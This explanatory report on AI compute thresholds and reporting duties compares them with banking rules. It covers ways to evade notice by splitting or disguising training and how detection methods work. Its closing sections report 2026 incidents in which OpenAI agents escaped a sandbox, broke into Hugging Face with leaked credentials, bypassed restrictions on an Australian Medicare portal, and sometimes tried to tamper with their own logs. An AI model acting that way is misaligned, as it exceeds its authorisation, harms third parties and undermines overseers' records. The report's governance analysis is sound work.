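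Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then push the total up again. In September 2025 the group forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, a threshold that misses the best models for a year or two fails when officials most want to know about them.

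A measure of total research compute would probably have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Final training runs are a small part of such spending. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after the developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market. A threshold on a company's yearly research compute would be closer to what a provider's meter records, and Anthropic's proposed test of $1 billion in research spending works in much the same way. Such a threshold would show regulators which companies to watch, but not which model a company was about to finish.

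### Which operations count

A developer that wants to comply still has to decide which compute to count. The EU AI Act uses the cumulative total, and one of its recitals includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data in that total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that President Biden's 2023 order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

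BIS's proposal partly filled this gap by defining training to include fine-tuning. But the threshold of 10^26 operations applied to each "training run", and the Federal Register text gave no method for adding runs together. Suppose a lab pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and post-trains it with another 4 × 10^25. Under the European method, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Under the American proposal, the lab could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. The Treasury wrote its aggregation rules for banks in 1987 to close the same kind of gap.

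Small counting conventions also affect the reported figure. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which BIS said counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report half the true figure.

It is not obvious which compute to count when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, which then picks up much of the large model's ability. The European recital covers the compute that generates the data, but does not clearly cover the compute that trained the large model. California's legislature took another approach in a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuned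 versions of those models.

However training compute is defined, developers count their own, and they have more reason to understate it than a bank has to understate a customer's cash. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on figures that developers report, and no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them.

### A threshold that drifts in two directions

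The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 cash threshold for inflation, so it covers ever smaller real sums. The coverage of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, but two trends affect it in opposite ways.

The compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in about 20 months. BIS said in 2024 that its 10^26 threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. But many developers soon pass a threshold that only the leaders could reach at first, so a regulator who wants reports only from the leaders has to keep raising it. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them.

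Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the lowest rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both thresholds. At the highest, the requirement would have dropped below 10^25 in less than seven months. A regulator who wants to catch models with a particular dangerous ability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. A yearly review might be enough at the lowest rate but would be far too slow at the highest.

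The right adjustment thus depends on whether the threshold is meant to find the most advanced developers or every model that can cause a particular harm. Researchers disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. All four would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three would also license or monitor training above a lower limit, which ranges from 10^22 to 10^25.

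### How late could a notice arrive?

A cluster exactly at BIS's proposed limit of 10^20 operations per second, working at its full rated speed, would pass the 10^26 threshold for training runs in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days.

Notices, however, would have been due only four times a year, on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October.

Suppose a lab with such a cluster decides in late December to start a run on 1 January. At full speed the run passes 10^26 on 12 January and ends. On 15 January the lab has to notify BIS of activities planned for the next six months, but this run is already over, so the lab need not mention it until 15 April, 104 days after it began. If BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on 15 May, four months after the lab finished the model.

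This is a worst case, because real runs don't reach full rated speed. At a third of that speed, the run would last about 35 days and would still be going on 15 January, so that day's notice would presumably cover it. In its explanation of the proposal, BIS also describes the six months as following the end of the quarter, not the date of the notice. On that reading, the January notice would have to include even the short run.

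The look-ahead makes the biggest difference to runs that a lab plans early.

| When the lab decides | How long the run lasts | Notice due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 October | Any length, from 1 January | 15 October | 78 days before the run starts |
| Late December | 1 January to early February | 15 January | 14 days after the start |
| Late December | 1 to 12 January | 15 April | 104 days after the start |

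Under the look-ahead, a lab must notify BIS before starting any run it plans more than 92 days ahead, because notification dates are never further apart than that. BIS would usually know about the lab already, since acquiring the cluster requires a separate notice. Without the look-ahead, labs would report each quarter's runs after the quarter ended, and all three runs would go unreported until April.

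The look-ahead misses runs that a lab didn't plan to take past the threshold. Suppose a lab expects a run to take 8 × 10^25 operations, likes the results and continues past 10^26. It has broken no rule, and its notice isn't due until the next quarterly date. This gap becomes more serious as hardware gets faster, since a cluster ten times the size of BIS's limit could pass 10^26 operations in 28 hours.

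The European two-week deadline works better at short notice because it starts from the event rather than a fixed date. The cluster in the example would pass 10^25 on 2 January, so the notice would be due no later than 16 January. A law could combine the two rules by requiring a quarterly notice of plans and setting a two-week deadline for reporting anything the plans left out.

### Joining up split work

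A lab could also avoid a notice by splitting its work, much as a customer splits cash. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms of this compute structuring. A customer can run the parts one after another, run them side by side, or disguise the training as some other kind of computing. They propose a way for cloud providers to detect all three, which depends on five assumptions:

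1. Fewer than ten providers can host the training of the most advanced models.
2. Providers can record the main facts about each job without reading the customer's code or data. These include the chips it uses, how long it runs and how much data moves between machines, and providers already collect most of them.
3. Providers can carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so they know which customer runs which job.
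4. Providers can share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
5. Developers want to finish training within a reasonable time, which the proposal takes to be 18 months at most. Most runs take about 100 days.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy to meet but accept that governments would have to agree on it. Under the fifth, the method only has to slow secret training, not make it impossible. If an evader has to spread a run over three years or more, the rest of the field will have moved on by the time the model is ready.

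The method first picks out each customer's jobs that might be training, and errs on the side of including too many. For every period in which the customer was active, it then adds up the compute used by jobs that ran in sequence, and by jobs that ran side by side if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train an advanced model within a few years, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

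Suppose a customer runs twelve jobs of 10^25 operations each, three at each of four providers. Each provider sees a total of only 3 × 10^25 operations, so, as with the $9,000 deposits at three banks, no single firm sees an event above the threshold of 10^26. Someone who holds all four sets of records can add them up to 1.2 × 10^26.

Providers would therefore have to report jobs well below the legal limit. Seferis and Fist suggest starting at 10^24 operations when the limit is 10^26. At full rated speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that lower number in under 12 days. The equivalent for cash would be a report on every transaction above $100, pooled across all banks.

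Their speed test would need a similarly low threshold. To keep anyone from finishing 10^26 operations in less than three years, regulators would have to set it near 10^18 operations per second, which is also the speed of about 1,000 H100s and one-hundredth of BIS's cluster limit. The method calls for inspecting a customer if its possible training jobs exceed either test's threshold, so a firm could be inspected for renting 1,000 chips for a fortnight. Seferis and Fist consider the false alarms acceptable because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But many more firms might rent 1,000 chips, and these are the firms an inspector would visit.

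The pooled records would be sensitive because they would show roughly how much computing every sizeable AI company was buying, and from whom. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. This would stop a casual reader from recognising the customers, but each customer needs the same identifier at every provider, so somebody has to keep the key linking identifiers to names. The checks on ownership also have to be good, because the method adds up each customer's jobs and counts two companies with a hidden common owner as two customers.

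A less ambitious version would rely on periodic audits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers send BIS or accredited auditors a list of each customer's total compute twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records. Providers can count total compute per customer more reliably than other measures. The paper also proposes a platform for providers to share information, because customers could split their work among them. A twice-yearly list would reveal a split run months after it ended, so it would help punish evasion but do little to stop it.

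A customer who disguises a job can add pointless activity but can't remove the operations that training needs, so disguise doesn't lower the total. Splitting a run into consecutive parts doesn't help either, as long as somebody adds them up. The method is weaker against parts that run at the same time, because it recognises them by the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist concede that it would fail if developers learned to train the parts almost independently. They think this is unproven at the scale of the largest models, and suggest that governments follow the research and turn to checks built into the chips if developers succeed.

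The paper argues for its method but does not test it on providers' records. Seferis and Fist say that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent the training of advanced models, so nobody knows how many innocent customers the method would flag or how many real runs it would miss. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and add that work on customer checks and monitoring is not advancing fast enough.

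Developers may split a training run across sites for an innocent reason. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 80,000 households use, and few sites can supply it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Like a series of $9,000 deposits, a split run doesn't prove evasion, and an inspector would still have to find out why the customer arranged the work that way.

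### Chips that nobody rents out

Detection through providers also misses developers that train on their own chips. To find these developers, the regulator depends on cluster thresholds. Rahman found that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, weaken these thresholds, although the extra cost still deters developers. Rahman and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to restrict AI development, so they study what a determined evader might do. Most developers today have little reason to go that far, because the reporting they would avoid is only a quarterly email.

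Rahman considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total, and a registry of most chips would make it harder to assemble a large hidden stock. He would also make owners register clusters with a lot of memory, not only those with high computing speed. Whistleblower programmes, inspections at short notice and forensic accounting would help find what the registry missed. He thinks limiting internet speed and monitoring internet traffic would probably not work.

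A chip registry would still use a threshold, but owning enough chips would trigger the report, whatever the owner did with them. The American export rule already works this way for shipments to certain companies in five countries. A registry with a low threshold would share the weakness of cash reports, since nearly every entry would concern a lawful owner. It would be easier to manage, though, because, as Barnett points out, a few factories make almost all advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Lowering the size at which a cluster must register would catch smaller sites but require more intrusive tracking. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent, which would let providers record more of the world's training.

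### A first filter, or the wrong measure?

Pistillo and colleagues argue for using compute as a first filter. Training a capable model requires a lot of compute, and because compute is expensive, a threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Its strongest advantage over tests of what a model can do is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Advance notice of the kind that BIS proposed would hardly be possible without such an estimate. They also argue that others can verify the figure after training, but regulators have not yet built the means to do so.

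Some proponents of a compute threshold want it to serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating it. They don't claim that compute measures danger. The EU uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in roughly this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as one of several ways to identify models with systemic risk, though currently the most concrete.

Critics doubt that a compute threshold picks out the right models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises Hooker's argument that risk does not rise steadily with training compute and that the relationship between them is unstable. Ansari himself objects that developers now get much of a model's ability from inference, the computing done when people use it. A model that takes longer over each answer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match one trained with far more compute. In his illustration,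 an ability that needs 10^26 operations of training when the model answers once might need only 10^24 when the model can use more compute on each answer. The EU Act and Biden's order set no threshold for inference.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that models use about four operations in inference for every one in training, and argues that any measure of performance should include both. But inference is a poor trigger for reporting. It consists of enormous numbers of small requests from many customers, whereas a training run is one large event, and Ansari notes that monitoring those requests affects users' privacy in a way that counting a training run does not. The hardware is also easier to hide, since a model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are necessary but not sufficient.

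Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is supposed to identify. A threshold is better at identifying companies than dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-5 run fell below 10^26 operations, but a company with OpenAI's resources would probably pass BIS's thresholds with another run or its clusters, and would then have to answer questions. BIS planned to ask about a company's "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by their abilities and number of parameters, not by training compute, so questions prompted by a larger run could have covered GPT-5 too. But BIS also said it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions, so a company might have refused to answer questions about a model that didn't.

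The threshold is a much worse filter for companies that never reach it. Such a company can fine-tune a model that somebody else has released, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, without ever having to notify anyone. There will probably be more of these companies as the compute needed for any given ability falls. Epoch AI expects open models that run on a personal computer to match the abilities of the most advanced models less than a year after those models appear. If that is right, a regulator notified of a new model has less than a year to prepare before people not covered by any threshold can do the same things.

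## What would suspicion reports and requests add for compute?

A suspicion trigger could reach companies that stay below every compute threshold, because a compute provider could report a customer of any size that gave it grounds for suspicion. A request could reach them too, once an official had their names. Either way, the government would learn only what the provider knows about its customers.

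In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they learned with the government. They probably collect some details about their largest customers anyway, which CNAS called "informal awareness". The November export rule has since pushed data centres abroad to check some customers, but it works through licences rather than suspicion reports.

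### What a provider can see

Providers already record the chip-hours they bill for, the type and number of chips, how the chips are linked, their power draw and their network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a provider could tell a regulator from such data without opening a customer's files.

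| What a regulator might ask | Could the provider answer? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer, and who owns it? | Probably, if it checks carefully |
| How many operations did the job use? | Yes, from the chips and the hours |
| Did the job train a model or run a finished one? | Probably, for large jobs |
| What data did the model learn from? | Not without seeing the customer's data |
| Did the customer run a particular safety test? | Not without seeing its code or data |
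| What does the customer want the model for? | Only by asking, and the answer is hard to verify |

The gaps would have affected President Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. A provider can count operations but can't see whether the data are DNA or novels, so it couldn't have told which threshold applied. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that this technology will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, but it needs more research.

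A bank is better placed than a compute provider to notice something odd. When a retired teacher receives $40,000 from abroad, her bank can compare the payment with her pension. A provider that rents 1,000 chips to a young company has little to compare that use with.

### Which warning signs could a provider judge?

Egan and Heim suggested what a "high-risk" profile might contain.

| Sign | Could a provider judge it? |
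|---|---|
| The customer is on a US sanctions or export-control list | Yes, if it knows the true owner |
| It comes from a country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list | Yes (in August 2023 the list held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar) |
| Its owners, board or managers have strong links to a "country of concern" | Partly, because people will disagree about which links are strong |
| It connects from such a country, or moves a lot of data to or from one | Yes, from network records, though honest firms do the same |
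| The source of its money is unclear | Partly, and a bank could judge it better |
| It asks for far more compute than today's leading models needed | Yes, from the order |

All but the last of these signs concern who the customer is, so they suit export controls, where the customer's identity is the whole problem. They would do little to help providers find an American company with known owners and ordinary investors that was training something dangerous. The last sign mostly describes the leading developers, whom every provider already knows, and a developer that copied GPT-5's methods would not show it.

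Egan and Heim also want providers to watch for work that doesn't match what the customer said it would do, such as training by a customer that said it would only run a finished model. This sign is the closest to what a bank looks for, because it concerns the customer's conduct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis in which the research institute RAND similarly argues that customer checks depend less on any compute threshold than on measurements that reveal who the user is and what they intend.

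Banks also have many crimes to look for. Training a large model is legal in the United States and the European Union, so outside the export rules a compute provider could suspect little more than a customer's failure to make a required notification. Heim and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which the provider demands proof of notification before it hands over the chips. The provider then only has to check paperwork, not judge whether a customer is suspicious.

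### Recognising training from the outside

Training and running a model use the same chips in different ways. A model answering a question makes one forward pass through its calculations for each piece of text it produces. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In a large training run, the chips then stop to exchange results before starting again. These differences affect the chips' power use, memory use and data traffic, so a provider may be able to recognise training without knowing what the model is learning.

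Earlier software recognised undisguised training with about 95% accuracy. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that nobody had systematically tested whether the software still worked when a customer disguised the job. It also found no published false-alarm rate for detection from power use. Studies later that year supplied some of these figures.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The runs included ordinary training, running finished models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the runs, they tried to disguise training as something else.

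The software classifies each run with a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. It classified 98.2% of runs correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. It worked nearly as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

The researchers then hid each type of disguise from the software until the test, as a real evader would. Average accuracy was 95.2% on disguises designed without studying the software's weaknesses, and 92.2% once they included disguises aimed at those weaknesses. Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 types. Against the hardest disguised jobs, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

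These results are good for measurements that are so easy to take, but the experiments were small. The largest used eight chips, while a leading developer trains on tens of thousands. Software trained on one model of data-centre chip usually worked on another, with accuracy above 90%, but the accuracy of software trained on consumer chips often fell below 50%. The method also depends on nobody altering the readings. A cloud customer can't alter them, because the provider controls the machine, but a developer with its own data centre might. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would need tamper-resistant features in the chips to deal with that.

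Other researchers avoid the problem by measuring electricity from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that identified 94% to 100% of undisguised training from the power supply signal alone.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) moves the meter out to the cable that feeds a whole rack or building, where an inspector could install and seal it. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a detectable rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, and the method tracks the drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

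When the operator made no effort to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight ways of hiding that the researchers tried worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding training needed between 93% and 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

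The study's power data all came from a mathematical model because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. They also point out that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so any other work with a similar cycle sets it off. A detection rate from simulated data is a reason to try the method on real buildings, but it is not enough to justify a penalty.

False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three alarms a day at an honest data centre. The daily test avoids this problem within a single day, but if an inspector repeated it for 100 days and the alarms were independent, about one honest site in ten would raise at least one.

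### Four good reports in a hundred

Suppose providers handle 10,000 large rentals a year and five of them are prohibited. The providers' checks catch 80% of the prohibited rentals and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. That gives four correct reports and about 100 mistaken ones, so 3.8% of the reports would be correct, about the same share as for a conscientious bank.

Better detection would not necessarily help. Suppose all 10,000 customers have said they will only run finished models, and five are secretly training. At the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, a provider would find all five but would also flag about 306 honest customers, and its precision would fall to 1.6%. More realistically, some customers would be openly training, and the software would flag nearly all of them too. A training detector is therefore useful only if the provider also has a record of what each customer said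 it would do.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask a customer for an explanation, as a bank does about a strange payment. If 90 of the 100 honest customers gave a convincing answer, 14 reports would remain, and four of them, or 29%, would be correct. But asking would also warn the four guilty customers.

A hundred mistaken reports would be a much smaller nuisance for compute than for banking. One small office could investigate 104 reports, and could probably cope if providers reported all 10,000 rentals. At two hours each, reading them would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 people working for a year. The burden would fall mainly on honest developers, because each report would show officials, and anyone who broke into the officials' files, how much computing a company was buying.

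### Would providers report too much or too little?

Takáts's model can be used to estimate the fine at which defensive filing would begin. In the example above, the checks leave 9,896 rentals unflagged, one of which is prohibited. Suppose the government discovers one in ten of the cases that providers miss, and each report costs $4,000 in staff time. A provider that cared only about money would report the flagged rentals once the fine passed about $1 million, and every unflagged rental as well once it passed about $396 million.

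A very wide range of fines between those two figures would produce selective reporting, because prohibited rentals are so rare that a firm can almost always safely stay silent about an ordinary customer.

The calculation assumes that providers know how rare prohibited training runs are, and they don't. Banks have decades of convicted customers to learn from, and subpoenas often show them which accounts mattered. Compute providers have no comparable history, and neither would the officials who judged their reports. A lawyer who has to apply a phrase like "reason to suspect" without being able to estimate the risk may well advise the provider to report anything unusual.

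Providers would also have reasons not to report their customers. Egan and Heim expect such a scheme to affect only a few customers of a few providers. A bank hardly notices losing a shop's account, but a provider could lose a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The law could keep reports secret, as it does for SARs, but a developer that rents from only one company would know who had reported it. Some providers also have close partnerships with the developers they would be reporting on, such as Microsoft with OpenAI, or Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Other providers train large models themselves.

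Providers therefore seem more likely to report too little than too much at first. They might neglect the duty until the first large penalty, as American banks once did with cash reports. After that, they could easily report too much, because they would have no past cases showing what a justified report looks like.

### Two incidents that the firm noticed late

AI developers know more about their own systems than compute providers do, so a suspicion trigger might work better for developers. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the trigger would depend heavily on what the company noticed.

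In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, because they inferred that it might hold answers to the test. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on the same day in August.

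| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team sees some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert. Staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal software server, and they shut it down |
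| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, but accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. One team saw the agents' behaviour in May, but a different team dealt with the alert in July, and the leaders of that response didn't know what the first team had seen.

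A legal deadline might have helped, but only if it had started running early. If a 72-hour limit like New York's had run from 5 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 20 July, a week after the break-in was over. Both dates assume that OpenAI would have recognised a reportable incident on 5 July, but at the time it regarded the matter as a fault it had fixed. A duty that covers "reason to suspect" would suit such a case better, since it doesn't require anyone to have concluded that the incident was reportable.

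Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring software detected it, and the company informed law enforcement. It could not tell them whose model was responsible.

The victim didn't notice the second incident either. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files without authorisation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) attributes the date to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI told the agency concerned on 10 September, 84 days later.

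Albanese made the matter public on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra as well.

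A reporting deadline would have cut the 84-day delay by less than half. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a report on a Russian technology site, says that OpenAI found the access in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. If so, the company took 44 to 74 days to notice and another 10 to 40 days to tell anyone. A 72-hour deadline would have saved 7 to 37 days. Like the banks in the FinCEN Files, OpenAI probably lost most of the time before any deadline would have begun to run.

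A compute provider would have been little help in either case. It would have seen a well-known American customer running tests, which matches none of the signs on Egan and Heim's list. Identity checks would have missed the agents at Hugging Face because the agents used passwords and access keys that real users had accidentally left online.

### Which records would a request need?

Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because several companies had kept logs. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first gave these logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own machines and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of days.

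*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that the company published later. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face took them from logs in an online workspace that the agent used, and compared them with its own platform's records.

Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers.

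Compute providers do not collect this kind of evidence for billing. Chip-hours would have shown only that OpenAI was using its chips. A request trigger for AI would therefore need two sets of records. Providers would record the customer's identity and ownership, which chips it used and for how long, and the traffic between those chips. Developers would keep a log of what their agents did, including which outside systems they contacted.

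Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see high-level usage figures on request, while the details stay confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. They also note that some countries make telephone and internet companies keep customer records for a fixed time. Compute providers keep theirs for as long as regulations or their own business needs require, so they largely decide the period themselves.

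How long firms should keep records depends on how late someone might ask for them. Hugging Face's investigators needed logs that were only days old. In the Medicare case, a developer that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had none from 18 June to review by August. Seferis and Fist allow for an evader who spreads a training run over 18 months. If officials asked about that run a year after it ended, a provider would need records going back two and a half years. Banks keep the documents behind a SAR for five years, which would be long enough in all of these cases.

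Storage is a minor obstacle. The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, taken every second from 100,000 chips for 100 days, come to about 7.8 trillion numbers, which at four bytes each would fill about 31 terabytes, or a few hard drives. Keeping the readings as well as the software's result would let an investigator apply a better detector later. The objection is privacy, because a detailed log of a developer's computing would interest its competitors.

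Logs also need protection from the systems they describe. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs. A rule requiring developers to keep agent logs would also have to require that the agents cannot alter them.

### Asking without a name

Requests could work better for compute than for cash in one respect, because there are far fewer firms to ask. FinCEN has to search thousands of institutions for a named suspect, whereas only a handful of providers can host the training of the most advanced models. An official could ask each of them for every customer that used more than 10^25 operations in the past year, and the answers would be short enough to read. A customer using 1,000 H100 chips at full speed would reach that total in 116 days. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may stop competitors from sharing such information,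 but asking each provider separately would avoid this problem.

Such a question would need a broader legal power than section 314(a), like the one that the European Commission has over developers.

Officials can also ask firms to search for a clue instead of a name. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the outside account and the server address. If an official had sent those details to the few companies able to build such agents, each could have searched its logs for them. OpenAI would probably have found a match if it had kept the logs and searched them properly.

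Heim and colleagues imagine a case in which officials have credible evidence that an unknown developer has trained an advanced model, and ask compute providers to confirm it. The evidence would usually be the model itself, so officials would be asking after training had ended. A developer that trains on its own chips has no provider for officials to ask.

A company that rents compute abroad may have a provider that doesn't have to answer the regulator's requests. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a related trade-off in restricting Chinese companies' use of American clouds. The US government has insight into these companies' activities while they rent from American providers, and would lose it if new restrictions drove them elsewhere.

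Even a famous developer can have a model that nobody outside knows to ask about. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Officials knew the company well, but before 20 July they had no obvious reason to ask it about that model.
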